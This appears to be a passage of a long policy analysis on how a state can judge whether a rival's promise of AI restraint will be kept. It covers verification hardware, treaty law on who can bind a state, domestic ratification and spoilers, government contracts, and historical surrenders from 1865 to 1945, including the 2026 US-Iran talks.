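Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach, and many of the solutions do not exist yet. Engineers need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. This is much harder than taking apart a radiation detector, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors. They also need open, heavily tested designs for the security features, and the makers of leading AI chips would have to adopt them. Even on a trustworthy chip, nobody has a reliable way to establish what a program did if its author tried to disguise it, and the separate equipment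 is not ready either.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but the work did not test a whole system against a hostile state. There is a precedent for solving such problems before governments agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI, and suggests short rounds of testing to find out what each verification system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. These could begin as unofficial exercises or in each country separately.

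## Whether the counterpart has authority to bind its side

Inspection can show that a state is keeping its promise now, but not whether the person who made it controls what the state will do later. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that its counterpart is sincere, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the other side's forces will obey the counterpart's orders. If the two are independent, the rival can be only 54% confident that the promise will be kept (0.9 × 0.6), however good its terms. If a broken promise means the rival is dominated, it faces a 46% chance of that, more than twice the level at which the rival in the running example attacks.

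Perfect proof of sincerity would raise the rival's confidence to only 60%. If the chance of sincerity were 90%, the rival would wait only if the chance of obedience were at least about 89%. Inspection could make up for the doubt if it caught at least about 71% of breaches early enough for the rival to attack with the usual loss of 20.

### Four kinds of authority

A counterpart can have authority in one sense and lack it in another.

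| Kind | Meaning | Someone who has only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The counterpart's own side has given permission for the promise | An envoy with secret permission to offer a one-year pause but no document to prove it, whose army would ignore the pause and whose next government could end it |
| Apparent authority | The counterpart's office, documents or past dealings give the recipient good reason to assume permission | A foreign minister who announces a pause that the leader has privately forbidden |
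| Authority to bind successors | The right to make a promise last under later governments | A legislature that can give a signed text lasting legal force, but cannot negotiate with foreigners or command troops |
| Ability to deliver | The practical power to make one's own side keep the promise | A general whose troops would stand down on request, although nobody has allowed the general to negotiate |

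Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, lacked the power to carry out an agreement he made with Washington in April 2026, during a ceasefire in the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran that February. *CHANGING OF THE GUARD* (Reyes, 2026) reports that he agreed to open the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, insisted on keeping it shut, and Iran attacked at least three ships that tried to pass. *Who runs Iran?* (The National, 2026) explains that the Guards answer to the Supreme Leader, not to the president or parliament.

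It is less clear whether Araghchi had permission to make the offer. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that Reyes cites, believed the Guards' commander had taken over the negotiating team. It also reported that a senior security official had accused Araghchi of exceeding his mandate in earlier talks. The Institute inferred much of this from outside, and any rival would have to do the same.

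### What treaty law presumes

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on who can bind a state. Under Article 7, a person represents a state if they produce full powers, a document in which the state names them to negotiate or sign. The document is unnecessary if the states' practice shows that they intended to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, but normally needs them to commit the state to it. Defence ministers and generals have no such exemption, so a rival that negotiates with one should ask for the document. A company's promise to a foreign government falls outside the Convention, which covers only treaties between states.

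Under Article 8, if someone signs without authority, their act has no legal effect unless their state later confirms it. This is awkward for the recipient, because the other state can wait to see if it likes the deal before deciding whether to confirm the act.

Even an authorised signature may not bind a state to a treaty. If the parties have agreed that the treaty needs ratification, a state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the signatory can end this duty by making clear that it will not join.

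A state that has consented to a treaty usually cannot invalidate that consent by arguing that it broke its own laws. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception if the consent violated a fundamentally important internal rule about who can make treaties, and the violation was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. If a prime minister accepted a limit on AI training without the parliamentary vote required by a well-known article of the constitution, the state might have a case. It would not have one if the missing step were an internal security review unknown to foreigners.

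Article 47 covers secret instructions. If an envoy is forbidden to accept any limit below 10²⁶ operations but signs a treaty setting the limit at 10²⁵, the treaty still binds the state unless the state told the other negotiators about the restriction before the envoy consented. Under Article 45, a state also loses both excuses if it learns the facts and then goes on treating the treaty as valid.

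These rules mostly protect a recipient who relies on apparent authority. That is sensible, because foreigners cannot investigate every internal instruction. But the rules determine only whether the state is legally bound. In the opening example, a treaty of undisputed validity would leave the rival's confidence at 54%, because the rival doubted whether the army would obey.

### Two negotiations at once

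Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a two-level game in which leaders negotiate both with each other and with the people at home whose support the deal needs. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal requires, whether or not there is a vote. Trade unions, for example, can refuse to ratify an austerity programme by withholding their cooperation. Ratification is not limited to democracies. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In an AI company, the board or the investors might have a similar role.

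A side's win-set is the set of deals it would ratify. Suppose one state's legislature will approve a treaty only if it provides for at least four inspections a year, and the other state's army will tolerate at most six. Any number from four to six can succeed. If the army lowers its limit to four, the treaty has to provide for exactly four, the best result the army could get. If it lowers its limit to three, no deal is possible, even if both leaders would gladly sign for five. A leader with difficult supporters can therefore drive a harder bargain, but runs a greater risk of getting no deal.

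Negotiators have a motive to exaggerate the limits on their authority. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The warning was true, and it was also useful to Washington. A rival that hears "my generals would never accept this" has to judge how much of the claim is exaggerated for bargaining.

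Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which the leader cannot get it ratified. For example, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. Involuntary defection comes from uncertainty about each side's win-set, the set of deals it would ratify, because negotiators who knew the win-sets exactly would never sign a deal that was sure to fail.

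A penalty of 120 deters a leader who would gain 100 by breaking a promise, but not a general who disobeys the leader and expects someone else to bear the penalty. To prevent involuntary defection, the penalty has to fall on the people who control the forbidden act. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the leader intended a breach, which would let a leader who cheated on purpose blame the generals.

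The Bonn summit of 1978 shows that a leader whose ability to deliver is in doubt can sometimes keep a promise. President Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control, although Congress had blocked his energy programme. Germany and Japan promised measures to stimulate their economies and enacted them more than six months before Carter acted. Carter might then have been tempted to break his word, but that would have done political and diplomatic damage, and he went ahead. Putnam also found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped it win. A promise of restraint in AI would likewise be safer if an influential group in the promising state wanted restraint for its own reasons.

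### Factions that wreck an agreement

Some factions go beyond refusing to ratify an agreement. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who see a peace as a threat to their interests and use violence to undermine it. Inside spoilers sign an agreement and then break it, usually in secret, while outside spoilers never join it and tend to attack it openly.

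Stedman objects to theories in which every spoiler, meaning anyone who breaks a peace, acts out of fear of betrayal. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as a share of power, and may accept peace if they get it. Total spoilers want all the power and treat any agreement as a tactic. Greedy spoilers expand or reduce their demands according to the losses and risks they expect. A security guarantee may satisfy a frightened faction but will not change the aims of a total spoiler.

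The remedy also depends on whether the resistance comes from the leader or the followers. In Rwanda, President Juvénal Habyarimana signed the Arusha Accords to end a civil war but was slow to carry them out, partly because he feared his followers would attack him. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he complied. The threat put pressure on Habyarimana but encouraged Hutu extremists outside the agreement. In 1994 they launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

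Stedman's cases are civil wars in which outsiders, usually the United Nations, supervised the peace. Two rival AI powers would probably have no such supervisor, so each would depend on the other to control its own spoilers. Resuming a war requires moving troops, but a small team with access to a model's weights might be able to break a state's promise about how it would use the model.

### Promises that outlast a government

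Even a leader who controls every faction today cannot control the next leader. In 2015 the United States, Iran and five other powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators warned in *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" any agreement that Congress had not approved. They added that President Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer.

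Iranian foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif called the senators' open letter a "propaganda ploy" and, PBS reported, replied that many international deals were also "mere executive agreements". Obama accused the senators of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", according to the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*.

The senators had no authority to negotiate, and Cotton opposed the talks, so Iran had reason to suspect their motives. But their claim about the president's powers was correct, and Iranian lawyers could check it. Obama had the authority to make the agreement and the power to carry it out while in office, but he could not bind his successor. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored the sanctions.

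When talks on reviving the agreement began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that this would not happen again. The Biden administration replied that the constitution did not allow it to give one, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Asking Claude’s Opinion* (2026), a blog post on how to make sanctions deals last. The talks broke down in 2022. In November 2026 Trump himself demanded a deal with Iran that would "supersede the President", but he named no mechanism that could stop a successor from reversing it, according to Gulf News' *Iran war at crossroads*. Iran's leadership had changed too. Trump said he had dealt with three different groups of Iranian leaders, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran*.

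A treaty would be more likely to last because it binds the state, whoever governs it. In the United States, it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to get. The Vienna Convention also lets a state withdraw in whatever way the treaty allows. If the treaty has no exit clause but implicitly permits withdrawal, the state must give at least twelve months' notice, which would give a rival time to respond.

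Suppose a promise has to survive two changes of government, and each new government has a 15% chance of revoking it. The promise has a 72% chance of surviving both. If revocation would lead to domination, the rival attacks at those odds. If a treaty lowered each new government's chance of revoking the promise to 10%, the promise would have an 81% chance of surviving, and the rival would wait.

### A government's promise to a company

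A rival might also hope to rely on a government's promises to its own companies. For example, a contract with an AI developer could forbid certain military uses of the developer's models. The AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War negotiated over this kind of term in 2026. In American law such a promise is weaker than it looks, because the government that signs the contract can also change the law.

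Two doctrines protect that freedom. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government may escape liability if a "public and general" act, such as a law that applies to everyone, prevents it from keeping a contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts*, the doctrine is meant to leave the government no worse off than a private party in the same position. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts do not read a contract as giving up the power to legislate unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The Congressional Research Service adds that an agency cannot give away Congress's power to regulate unless Congress has unmistakably allowed it to.

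The government tried both defences before the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, they let each buyer count as an asset the gap between what it paid, including the debts it took on, and what the failing thrift's assets were worth. This asset was called supervisory goodwill. For example, a buyer that took over assets worth 100 and debts of 130 could count the missing 30 towards its required capital reserves.

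In 1989 Congress forbade thrifts to count goodwill in this way. Three thrifts that had relied on the promise sued. Regulators had already seized and liquidated two of them for having too little capital.

The thrifts won by seven votes to two. Four justices held that the government had promised to bear the loss if the law changed, rather than to leave the law alone, and that paying damages would not stop Congress from legislating. Three others thought the government had promised, in unmistakable terms, to regulate the thrifts in a particular way. The sovereign acts defence failed because everyone could foresee that the rules might change, and the contracts existed partly to settle who would pay if they did.

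The thrifts won the right to damages, but they did not get their old treatment back, because Congress had made it illegal. Damages may be an adequate remedy for a bank, but they are little use to a foreign rival. Suppose Congress overrode a contract that barred the military from using a model to attack other states, and a court awarded the developer 60. Like the penalty of 60 in the earlier example, this award would not deter a government that gained 100 by dominating the rival, and the rival would receive none of the money.

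### Testing authority

Credentials are the easiest test of authority, but they can establish only that a person may sign, not that anyone will obey. *US-Iran agreement signed; key issues remain unresolved as negotiations advance* (Liebergen, 2026) reported that Trump and Iran's president signed an agreement at Versailles in June 2026. Few signatures carry more formal authority, but the Revolutionary Guards do not answer to Iran's president, and the agreement later collapsed amid renewed fighting. Missing credentials can also mislead, particularly in wartime, when an envoy with real backing may be unable to carry written proof.

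A better test of power is to ask for a small act that only someone who holds that power could order. Suppose the rival is initially 60% sure that its counterpart controls a force, and asks it to stop the force's patrols for twelve hours on a date the rival chooses. The patrols will stop 95% of the time if the counterpart is in control, and 10% of the time by coincidence if it is not. If they stop, the rival becomes 93% sure that the counterpart is in control. Combined with 90% confidence in the counterpart's sincerity, this makes the rival 84% sure of the promise, so it waits.

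The result depends on how hard the act is to fake. If the real commanders would do the counterpart a small favour half the time, the same pause raises the rival's belief in the counterpart's authority only to 74%. The rival is then only 67% confident in the promise, so it attacks. Soldiers who will hold their fire for twelve hours may still refuse to give up their weapons. A failed test doesn't prove that the counterpart lacks authority, either. The Guards kept the Strait of Hormuz shut while the United States was blockading Iranian ports, but a leader in full control might have done the same to get better terms.

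The rival can also ask for confirmation through a channel independent of the counterpart. In September 2026 Araghchi met American envoys in New York, and Trump called the meeting "very good". Gulf News' *Divisions emerge in Tehran over US-Iran talks in New York* reports that Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Guards, then said Iran's policymaking bodies had not "authorised" the contact, while the foreign ministry defended it. Tasnim may have been exposing a negotiator without a mandate, or helping a faction ruin a deal it disliked.

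Two channels that agreed would be reassuring only if they had separate access to the person in charge. Iran's new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not appeared in public since an airstrike injured him in February. Foreign Minister Araghchi said that he had never met Khamenei and that a six-member committee had led the nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. Two Iranian officials who vouched for the leader's approval might have been repeating the same unconfirmed message.

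Formal ratification commits more people to a promise, including some who could otherwise wreck it. Ynet's *United at the front, divided at home* reports that 12 of the 13 members of Iran's Supreme National Security Council approved the April ceasefire, including senior figures in the Guards and the army. The ceasefire still collapsed, though this does not prove that the twelve were insincere, since the United States also resumed its strikes. But the one opponent, Saeed Jalili, was a leading figure in a hardline movement whose influence went far beyond his single vote. His allies used rallies and the state broadcaster to turn opinion against negotiation, and crowds at the former Supreme Leader's funeral insulted the president as a "compromiser".

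## Surrenders in which the envoy's authority was in doubt

Near the end of the American Civil War, and three times in Europe during the Second World War, one side offered to surrender through someone whose authority to do so was uncertain. These surrenders are well documented, so the proof each recipient demanded can be compared with what the surrendering forces later did.

### Sherman and Johnston, April 1865

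In the American Civil War, General Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's main army on 9 April 1865. General Joseph E. Johnston, who still had a Confederate army in North Carolina, met the Union general William T. Sherman on 17 April at Bennett Place, a farmhouse near Durham Station. Sherman had said beforehand that he would offer the terms Lee had received and keep out of civil policy, according to Emerging Civil War's *Stacking Arms* (2025). Those terms covered only soldiers, who gave up their weapons and went home.

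Johnston offered to end the whole war instead of surrendering one army. Sherman recalled in his memoirs that Johnston assured him the other Confederate armies would obey an order from Johnston to surrender. On 18 April Johnston brought John Breckinridge, the Confederate Secretary of War, to advise on the law. Sherman objected to a civil official attending, and Civil War Cavalry (2015) reports that he let Breckinridge stay only as a major general. Breckinridge therefore could not act as Secretary of War, the office that could have given orders to the other armies and might have supported Johnston's claim.

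Sherman also lacked the authority for the terms he offered Johnston, as Civil War Months' *Johnston Surrenders to Sherman* (2025) notes. He feared that Johnston's soldiers would scatter and fight on as guerrillas, and he remembered that President Lincoln, who had since been assassinated, had urged leniency in late March. Sherman didn't know that Lincoln had withdrawn permission for Virginia's legislature to meet, as North Carolina History Project's *Confederate Surrender at Bennett's Place* points out, so he was acting on an outdated idea of what Washington wanted.

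North Carolina Historic Sites' *April 18, 1865 Agreement* reproduces the document that the Union general William T. Sherman and the Confederate general Joseph E. Johnston signed. It set out a truce that either commander could end by giving notice. The Confederate armies would take their weapons to state arsenals and disband, and the president would recognise the southern state governments once their officials had sworn loyalty. In the last paragraph, both generals admitted that they lacked full power to carry out these terms and pledged to obtain it.

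Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, gave Johnston his approval of the terms, but in Washington President Andrew Johnson and the cabinet unanimously rejected them. Civil War Months' *The Result was a Disapproval* (2025) adds that the Secretary of War, Edwin Stanton, hinted at treason. General Ulysses S. Grant, the Union's commanding general, defended Sherman but agreed that the terms could not stand. By 24 April Grant had taken the decision to Sherman in Raleigh, along with an order that federal troops should not obey Sherman.

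The wait for approval made Johnston less able to guarantee the surrender of even his own army. Soldiers deserted in large numbers during the truce, thieves robbed his headquarters, and the officers barely controlled the men who stayed, according to American Battlefield Trust's *Bennett Place Surrender*. On the evening of 24 April, Johnston received notice that fighting would resume at noon on 26 April.

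Sherman and Johnston met again on 26 April and signed a narrower, purely military convention. North Carolina Historic Sites' *April 26, 1865 Agreement* shows that it covered only the troops under Johnston's command, who would deposit their weapons at Greensboro for the United States Army. Each officer and man would also promise in writing not to take up arms again. Sherman no longer had to rely on Johnston's claim about other armies, and he had a separate promise from each soldier in case Johnston's was not enough. Most of the remaining troops complied. Other Confederate commanders surrendered separately in May and June.

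### Italy, August and September 1943

After Mussolini fell in July 1943, Marshal Pietro Badoglio's government kept fighting beside Germany while looking for a way out of the war. On 15 August General Giuseppe Castellano of the Italian high command arrived at the British embassy in Madrid under a false name. The Allied commander Harold Alexander wrote in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1950) that Castellano had no written credentials but claimed to be Badoglio's accredited representative.

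Castellano had a letter of introduction from D'Arcy Osborne, the British minister to the Vatican. According to *The Surrender Preliminaries*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the British checked the letter with Osborne, who confirmed that it was genuine and obtained a signed statement from Badoglio that Castellano could speak for him. This was good evidence because it came through a channel that Castellano did not control.

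It was unclear what the Italian envoy, Castellano, had authority to promise. On 19 August General Walter Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied commander-in-chief Dwight Eisenhower, read him the armistice terms in Lisbon. (The minutes say 18 August, but Smith did not arrive until the next day.) Castellano replied that he had no power to accept them and had come to arrange for Italy to change sides. When he returned to Rome, the foreign minister complained that he had not been authorised to offer even that. Castellano answered that nobody had given him precise instructions.

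Rome had meanwhile sent a second envoy, partly because it had heard nothing from Castellano and partly because a rival general, Giacomo Carboni, distrusted Castellano. General Giacomo Zanussi reached Lisbon on 25 August with no papers. He brought a prisoner as his credentials, the British general Adrian Carton de Wiart, who was easy to recognise because he had lost an eye and an arm. Zanussi worked for the Italian army's chief of staff, Mario Roatta, whom the Allies believed to be pro-German. They wondered whether the two envoys represented two factions, one of them working with Germany.

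Smith had Zanussi brought to Algiers and was prepared to detain him if he proved to be an impostor. Zanussi's information about German forces agreed with other sources, and he convinced his questioners that he was genuine. But the second mission had caused confusion, because the British had given Zanussi a longer and harsher set of terms, which Castellano did not read until he had signed the short ones.

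At Cassibile in Sicily on 31 August, Smith began by asking Castellano whether he had full power to sign, and Castellano again said no. The next day Rome radioed that its reply was "affirmative". *The Italian Decision*, another chapter of the official history, concludes that Badoglio had not really made up his mind. He told nobody to prepare to cooperate with the Allies.

Castellano returned to Cassibile on 2 September believing that the radio message had settled the matter. According to *The Armistice*, when he admitted that he still could not sign, the Allied officers walked out and ignored the Italians for several hours. Smith then suggested that Castellano radio Rome for permission and that the government confirm it through Osborne. At about 2 p.m. on 3 September, Badoglio replied that the earlier message had contained "implicit acceptance". The Allies insisted on explicit authority, which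 arrived at about 5 p.m., and Castellano signed at 5.15.

The Allies were insistent because they planned to land at Salerno on 9 September and feared defeat if the Italians joined the Germans in resisting. As part of the deal, they had offered to send an American airborne division to Rome. Castellano promised that Italian troops would secure the airfields and that anti-aircraft guns would hold their fire. Under further questioning that night, he admitted that silencing every gun would be enormously difficult. The division's commander, Matthew Ridgway, protested, so the Allies sent two officers to Rome to find out whether the plan could work.

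General Maxwell Taylor and Colonel William Gardiner entered Rome on the evening of 7 September, disguised as captured airmen. According to *The Renunciation*, Carboni, whose troops were supposed to protect the airborne landing, told them he had ammunition for only a few hours of fighting. They insisted on seeing Badoglio, who agreed with Carboni. At about 1 a.m. on 8 September, Badoglio wrote to Eisenhower that he could no longer accept an immediate armistice. Taylor radioed a code word to cancel the operation. Sixty-two aircraft were already circling over Sicily when the cancellation reached them.

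Eisenhower refused to release Badoglio from the agreement. He replied that Badoglio's "accredited representative has signed an agreement with me", threatened to publish the full record, and announced the armistice on the radio at 6.30 that evening. The king and his advisers had begun an emergency meeting at 6.15. According to *The Surrender*, Carboni proposed that the king disavow Castellano's negotiations and, if necessary, dismiss Badoglio. An officer who had attended the signing warned that once the Allies published the documents, Italy could not return to its alliance with Germany. Support for disavowal ended when news of Eisenhower's broadcast arrived. The king chose the armistice, and Badoglio announced it at 7.45.

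Smith's insistence on explicit authority probably helped. If the Allies had settled for "implicit acceptance", the king could more easily have claimed that Castellano had exceeded his powers. The telegram gave Badoglio more to lose by breaking his word, though it did not show that he was determined to keep it.

The telegram could not make the Italian army effective. In his announcement, Badoglio told the forces to stop fighting the Allies and to resist attacks "from any other quarter", but he did not name Germany. Roatta had a plan for attacking the Germans but would not activate it without an order from the head of the high command, who wanted Badoglio's consent, and nobody could find Badoglio. At about 5 a.m. on 9 September the king and Badoglio fled Rome, and the military chiefs soon followed.

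*The Dissolution* records that Italy's main fleet left La Spezia, lost the battleship *Roma* to German aircraft, and met its British escort on 10 September. The army largely disintegrated, including at least half a million men in northern Italy and occupied France, and over 600,000 in the Balkans, Greece and the Aegean. The troops defending Rome capitulated to the Germans on 10 September. Italy stopped fighting the Allies and gave up most of its fleet, but provided little of the military help that Castellano had offered.

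### Operation Sunrise, 1945

In early 1945 Karl Wolff, the senior SS general in Italy, offered through Italian and Swiss intermediaries to arrange the surrender of the German forces there. Allen Dulles, who ran American intelligence from Bern, had reason to doubt the offer, because the SS was a Nazi organisation with its own chain of command and Wolff might have been trying to divide the Allies or save himself.

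On 3 March an aide to Dulles gave Wolff's representatives the names of two prisoners the Americans wanted released: Ferruccio Parri, a leader of the Italian resistance, and Antonio Usmiani, who had spied for the Allies. Five days later the SS delivered both men to Switzerland, and Wolff met Dulles in Zurich. Wolff had taken a risk, because he would have struggled to explain Parri's release to Hitler.

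The release showed that Wolff was serious and that the SS obeyed him, but not whether the regular army, which did most of the fighting, would do the same. Wolff hoped to win over its commander in Italy, Field Marshal Albert Kesselring. Within days Hitler moved Kesselring to the western front, and Wolff had to start again with Kesselring's successor, General Heinrich von Vietinghoff, who hesitated for weeks.

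The talks alarmed the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States told Moscow about the contact but refused to let Soviet officers take part in the meetings in Switzerland. On 3 April Stalin wrote to President Roosevelt that the Western Allies had made a deal in which the Germans would let them advance east in return for easier terms. Roosevelt angrily denied it. Wolff's lack of authority over the army made this suspicion harder to remove, because weeks of meetings without a surrender could look like bargaining. In late April the American and British military chiefs ordered Dulles to break off contact. They relented a few days later, after officers had arrived in Switzerland with written authority from both Wolff and Vietinghoff.

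The two officers signed the surrender at Caserta on 29 April, with a Soviet general present, and it was to take effect on 2 May. Vietinghoff's representative said that he was exceeding his instructions. Kesselring, whose command had just expanded to include Italy, then dismissed Vietinghoff. Vietinghoff's chief of staff mutinied and arrested the replacement, and the generals argued into the night of 1 May. The German officers had sworn loyalty to Hitler, and the news of his death weakened the case for fighting on. Kesselring gave way early the next morning, and the surrender took effect on time.

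### Reims and Berlin, May 1945

In the autumn of 1918, Germany's army leaders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, told their government to seek an armistice. A civilian politician, Matthias Erzberger, led the delegation that signed it on 11 November. A general and a naval captain also signed, but Hindenburg was not there. The German army stopped fighting and withdrew as promised. But its former leaders later spread the story that civilians at home had betrayed an undefeated army, and nationalists murdered Erzberger in 1921. During the Second World War, Allied planners wanted the German high command to sign any surrender itself, so that it could not blame civilians again.

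After Hitler's death Admiral Karl Dönitz led what was left of the German government. His first envoy, Admiral Hans-Georg von Friedeburg, reached Eisenhower's headquarters at Reims on 5 May without authority to surrender all German forces. Smith, who had questioned Castellano in 1943, would not accept less. Dönitz sent General Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, and then radioed him permission to sign. Jodl signed at 2.41 a.m. on 7 May. He also signed an undertaking that the chief of the high command and the commanders of the army, navy and air force would come to a place the Allies chose, with full powers to ratify the surrender.

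The Soviet representative at Reims, General Ivan Susloparov, also lacked clear authority. He signed before his instructions arrived from Moscow, and they forbade him to sign. Stalin wanted a ceremony in Berlin, which Soviet troops had captured, with a Soviet commander presiding. Stalin also had reason to doubt the Reims surrender, because German troops were still fighting in the east while surrendering in the west.

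On the night of 8–9 May, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed in Berlin for the high command and the army, Friedeburg for the navy, and General Hans-Jürgen Stumpff for the air force in place of its commander. Stalin's objections explain why the ceremony took place in Berlin, but the demand that the heads of the services attend came earlier, since Jodl had already promised this at Reims. The memory of 1918 explains that demand better. It also had a practical purpose, because isolated units were more likely to obey an order from the head of their own service.

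Most German forces obeyed, but some units in Bohemia fought on for several days as they tried to reach the American lines and avoid Soviet captivity. After the war, German generals could not plausibly claim that civilians had surrendered without them. This was partly because of the signatures, but also because Allied armies occupied the whole country and left little doubt about who had won.

### Which tests predicted delivery

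The recipients used five kinds of test, and each gave evidence about a different part of the promise.

| Test | Example | What it established | Did it predict delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Osborne's check on Castellano | Badoglio had sent him | No, because Badoglio himself wavered |
| Explicit permission to sign | The telegrams to Castellano and Jodl | The government had approved the signature | Partly in Italy, mostly in Germany |
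| A small act that requires power | Wolff's release of two prisoners | The SS obeyed Wolff | Not for the regular army |
| Questions to the people who must carry out the promise | Taylor and Gardiner's visit to Rome | The Italians would not protect the airborne landing | Yes |
| Separate promises from each part of a force | The soldiers' pledges in North Carolina, the service heads in Berlin | Each part had accepted the surrender | Mostly |

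Taylor and Gardiner's visit to Rome was the most informative test. In one evening they learned that the commander who was supposed to protect the landing thought it was hopeless, which three weeks of questions about Castellano's powers had not revealed. A government that doubts a rival's promise about AI could ask to meet the people who run the data centres or command the relevant forces, as well as the minister who signs.

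The prisoner release tested Wolff's power over the SS, but Dulles needed to know whether the army would follow him. Suppose Dulles had initially put the chance of that at 40%. If the SS would have released the prisoners whether or not the army was willing, the release should not have changed this figure. The arrival of Vietinghoff's own officer with written authority was better evidence. If this would happen 90% of the time when the army was going to surrender and 20% of the time when it was not, the officer's arrival would raise the chance to 75%. That would still be too low for the rival in the running example. Vietinghoff's dismissal the day after the signing shows that some doubt was reasonable.

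Written authority was a poor guide to what an army would do, but it made disavowal harder in Rome and gave the German officers at Caserta something definite to carry out. Its value depended on whether the chain of command still worked. Jodl was authorized by a leader whom most German units still obeyed, whereas Badoglio's government fled within hours of announcing the armistice and left its troops without clear orders.

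Recipients of a surrender should also check their own side's authority to accept its terms. Sherman and Susloparov both signed agreements that their governments rejected. Sherman's mistake gave Johnston's army eight days to fall apart. In a dispute over AI, a similar delay could give the stronger side time to extend its lead.

Four cases are too few to show how reliable any test is. Even if one test had been right in all four, that could have been luck, since a test that is right only half the time would do this once in sixteen. The cases are also not independent, because Smith dealt with both Castellano and Jodl and could apply in 1945 what he had learned in 1943. The recipients used several tests together, so their effects are hard to separate. These surrenders are famous partly because they had at least some success, and envoys whose governments disowned them early may have left few records.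 The cases therefore probably make weak credentials look safer than they are.

Some of the evidence is also unreliable. *The Italian Decision* has only the participants' much later memoirs as sources for the meeting in Rome on 1 September 1943 at which Badoglio heard the Allied terms. *The Renunciation* calls Carboni's version of the talk with Taylor "highly fictitious".

These surrenders differ from the AI case mainly in the balance of power. The Confederacy, Italy and Germany were losing, and their enemies could punish a broken promise almost at once. Eisenhower could threaten Badoglio with ruin because Italy was caught between two stronger armies. Because of the power-shift problem, such a threat might not work against a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

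## Getting a surrender or ceasefire recognised and obeyed

Even a leader with full authority to stop fighting needs the enemy to receive the signal, understand it and believe that it is not a trick. The leader's own troops must also receive the order, believe that it is genuine and obey it. If there is a 90% chance that the enemy accepts the signal and an independent 80% chance that the troops obey the order, the chance that the fighting stops is only 72%.

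Frank's 2015 conference paper, *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, stresses that Japan's surrender in August 1945 required a legitimate authority to decide to surrender and the armed forces then to comply. American military chiefs were unsure that either would happen. No Japanese government had ever surrendered to a foreign power, and no Japanese unit had surrendered during the war. If the government surrendered but the forces did not, the United States might have to defeat four to five million men piecemeal. According to the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, Japanese leaders, including the Emperor, also doubted that the armed forces would comply, because they had been defying the government for at least 15 years.

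### The Emperor's position

In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the United States, Britain and China called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's forces. On 10 August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, Japan offered through Switzerland to accept, provided that nothing in the declaration "prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". Frank argues that this condition went well beyond keeping the throne, since it would have let the Emperor veto an occupying army's reforms.

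ibiblio's *Surrender of Japan* reproduces the reply that the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, sent the next day. Byrnes refused the condition but gave the Emperor a task. The Emperor would be subject to an Allied Supreme Commander, and would have to order every Japanese force, wherever it was, to stop fighting and give up its weapons. The Allies therefore kept in place the one person whose order the troops were most likely to obey. ibiblio's *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter of General Douglas MacArthur's official reports, confirms that the plan for occupying the country depended on the Emperor's hold over his people.

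The army minister, Korechika Anami, and others objected that the reply did not guarantee the imperial system. President Truman stopped the strategic bombing on 12 August, but the bombers received orders to resume on the 13th because no answer had come. The Japanese government was still debating the reply, but its silence looked like a refusal. On 14 August the Emperor overruled the objectors. Japan's acceptance repeated, almost word for word, Byrnes's list of the orders the Emperor would give, which left little room for a later dispute about what he had agreed to.

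The Allies gave less in return than a treaty partner would have. In September, Washington told MacArthur that relations with Japan "do not rest on a contractual basis" (U.S. State Department, *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur (Message No. 1)*, 1945). The United States would carry out what it had said at Potsdam, but as its own policy, not as an obligation to Japan.

### A forged order in Tokyo

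On the night of 14 August a group of officers under Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to prevent the surrender. They won over the colonel of an Imperial Guards regiment by telling him, falsely, that Anami and the army's chief of staff supported them. The commander of the Guards division, General Takeshi Mori, refused to join. Hatanaka killed him and used his official stamp on a false order that sent more troops to occupy the palace. The rebels cut telephone lines and spent hours searching for the recording of the Emperor's surrender speech, but never found it.

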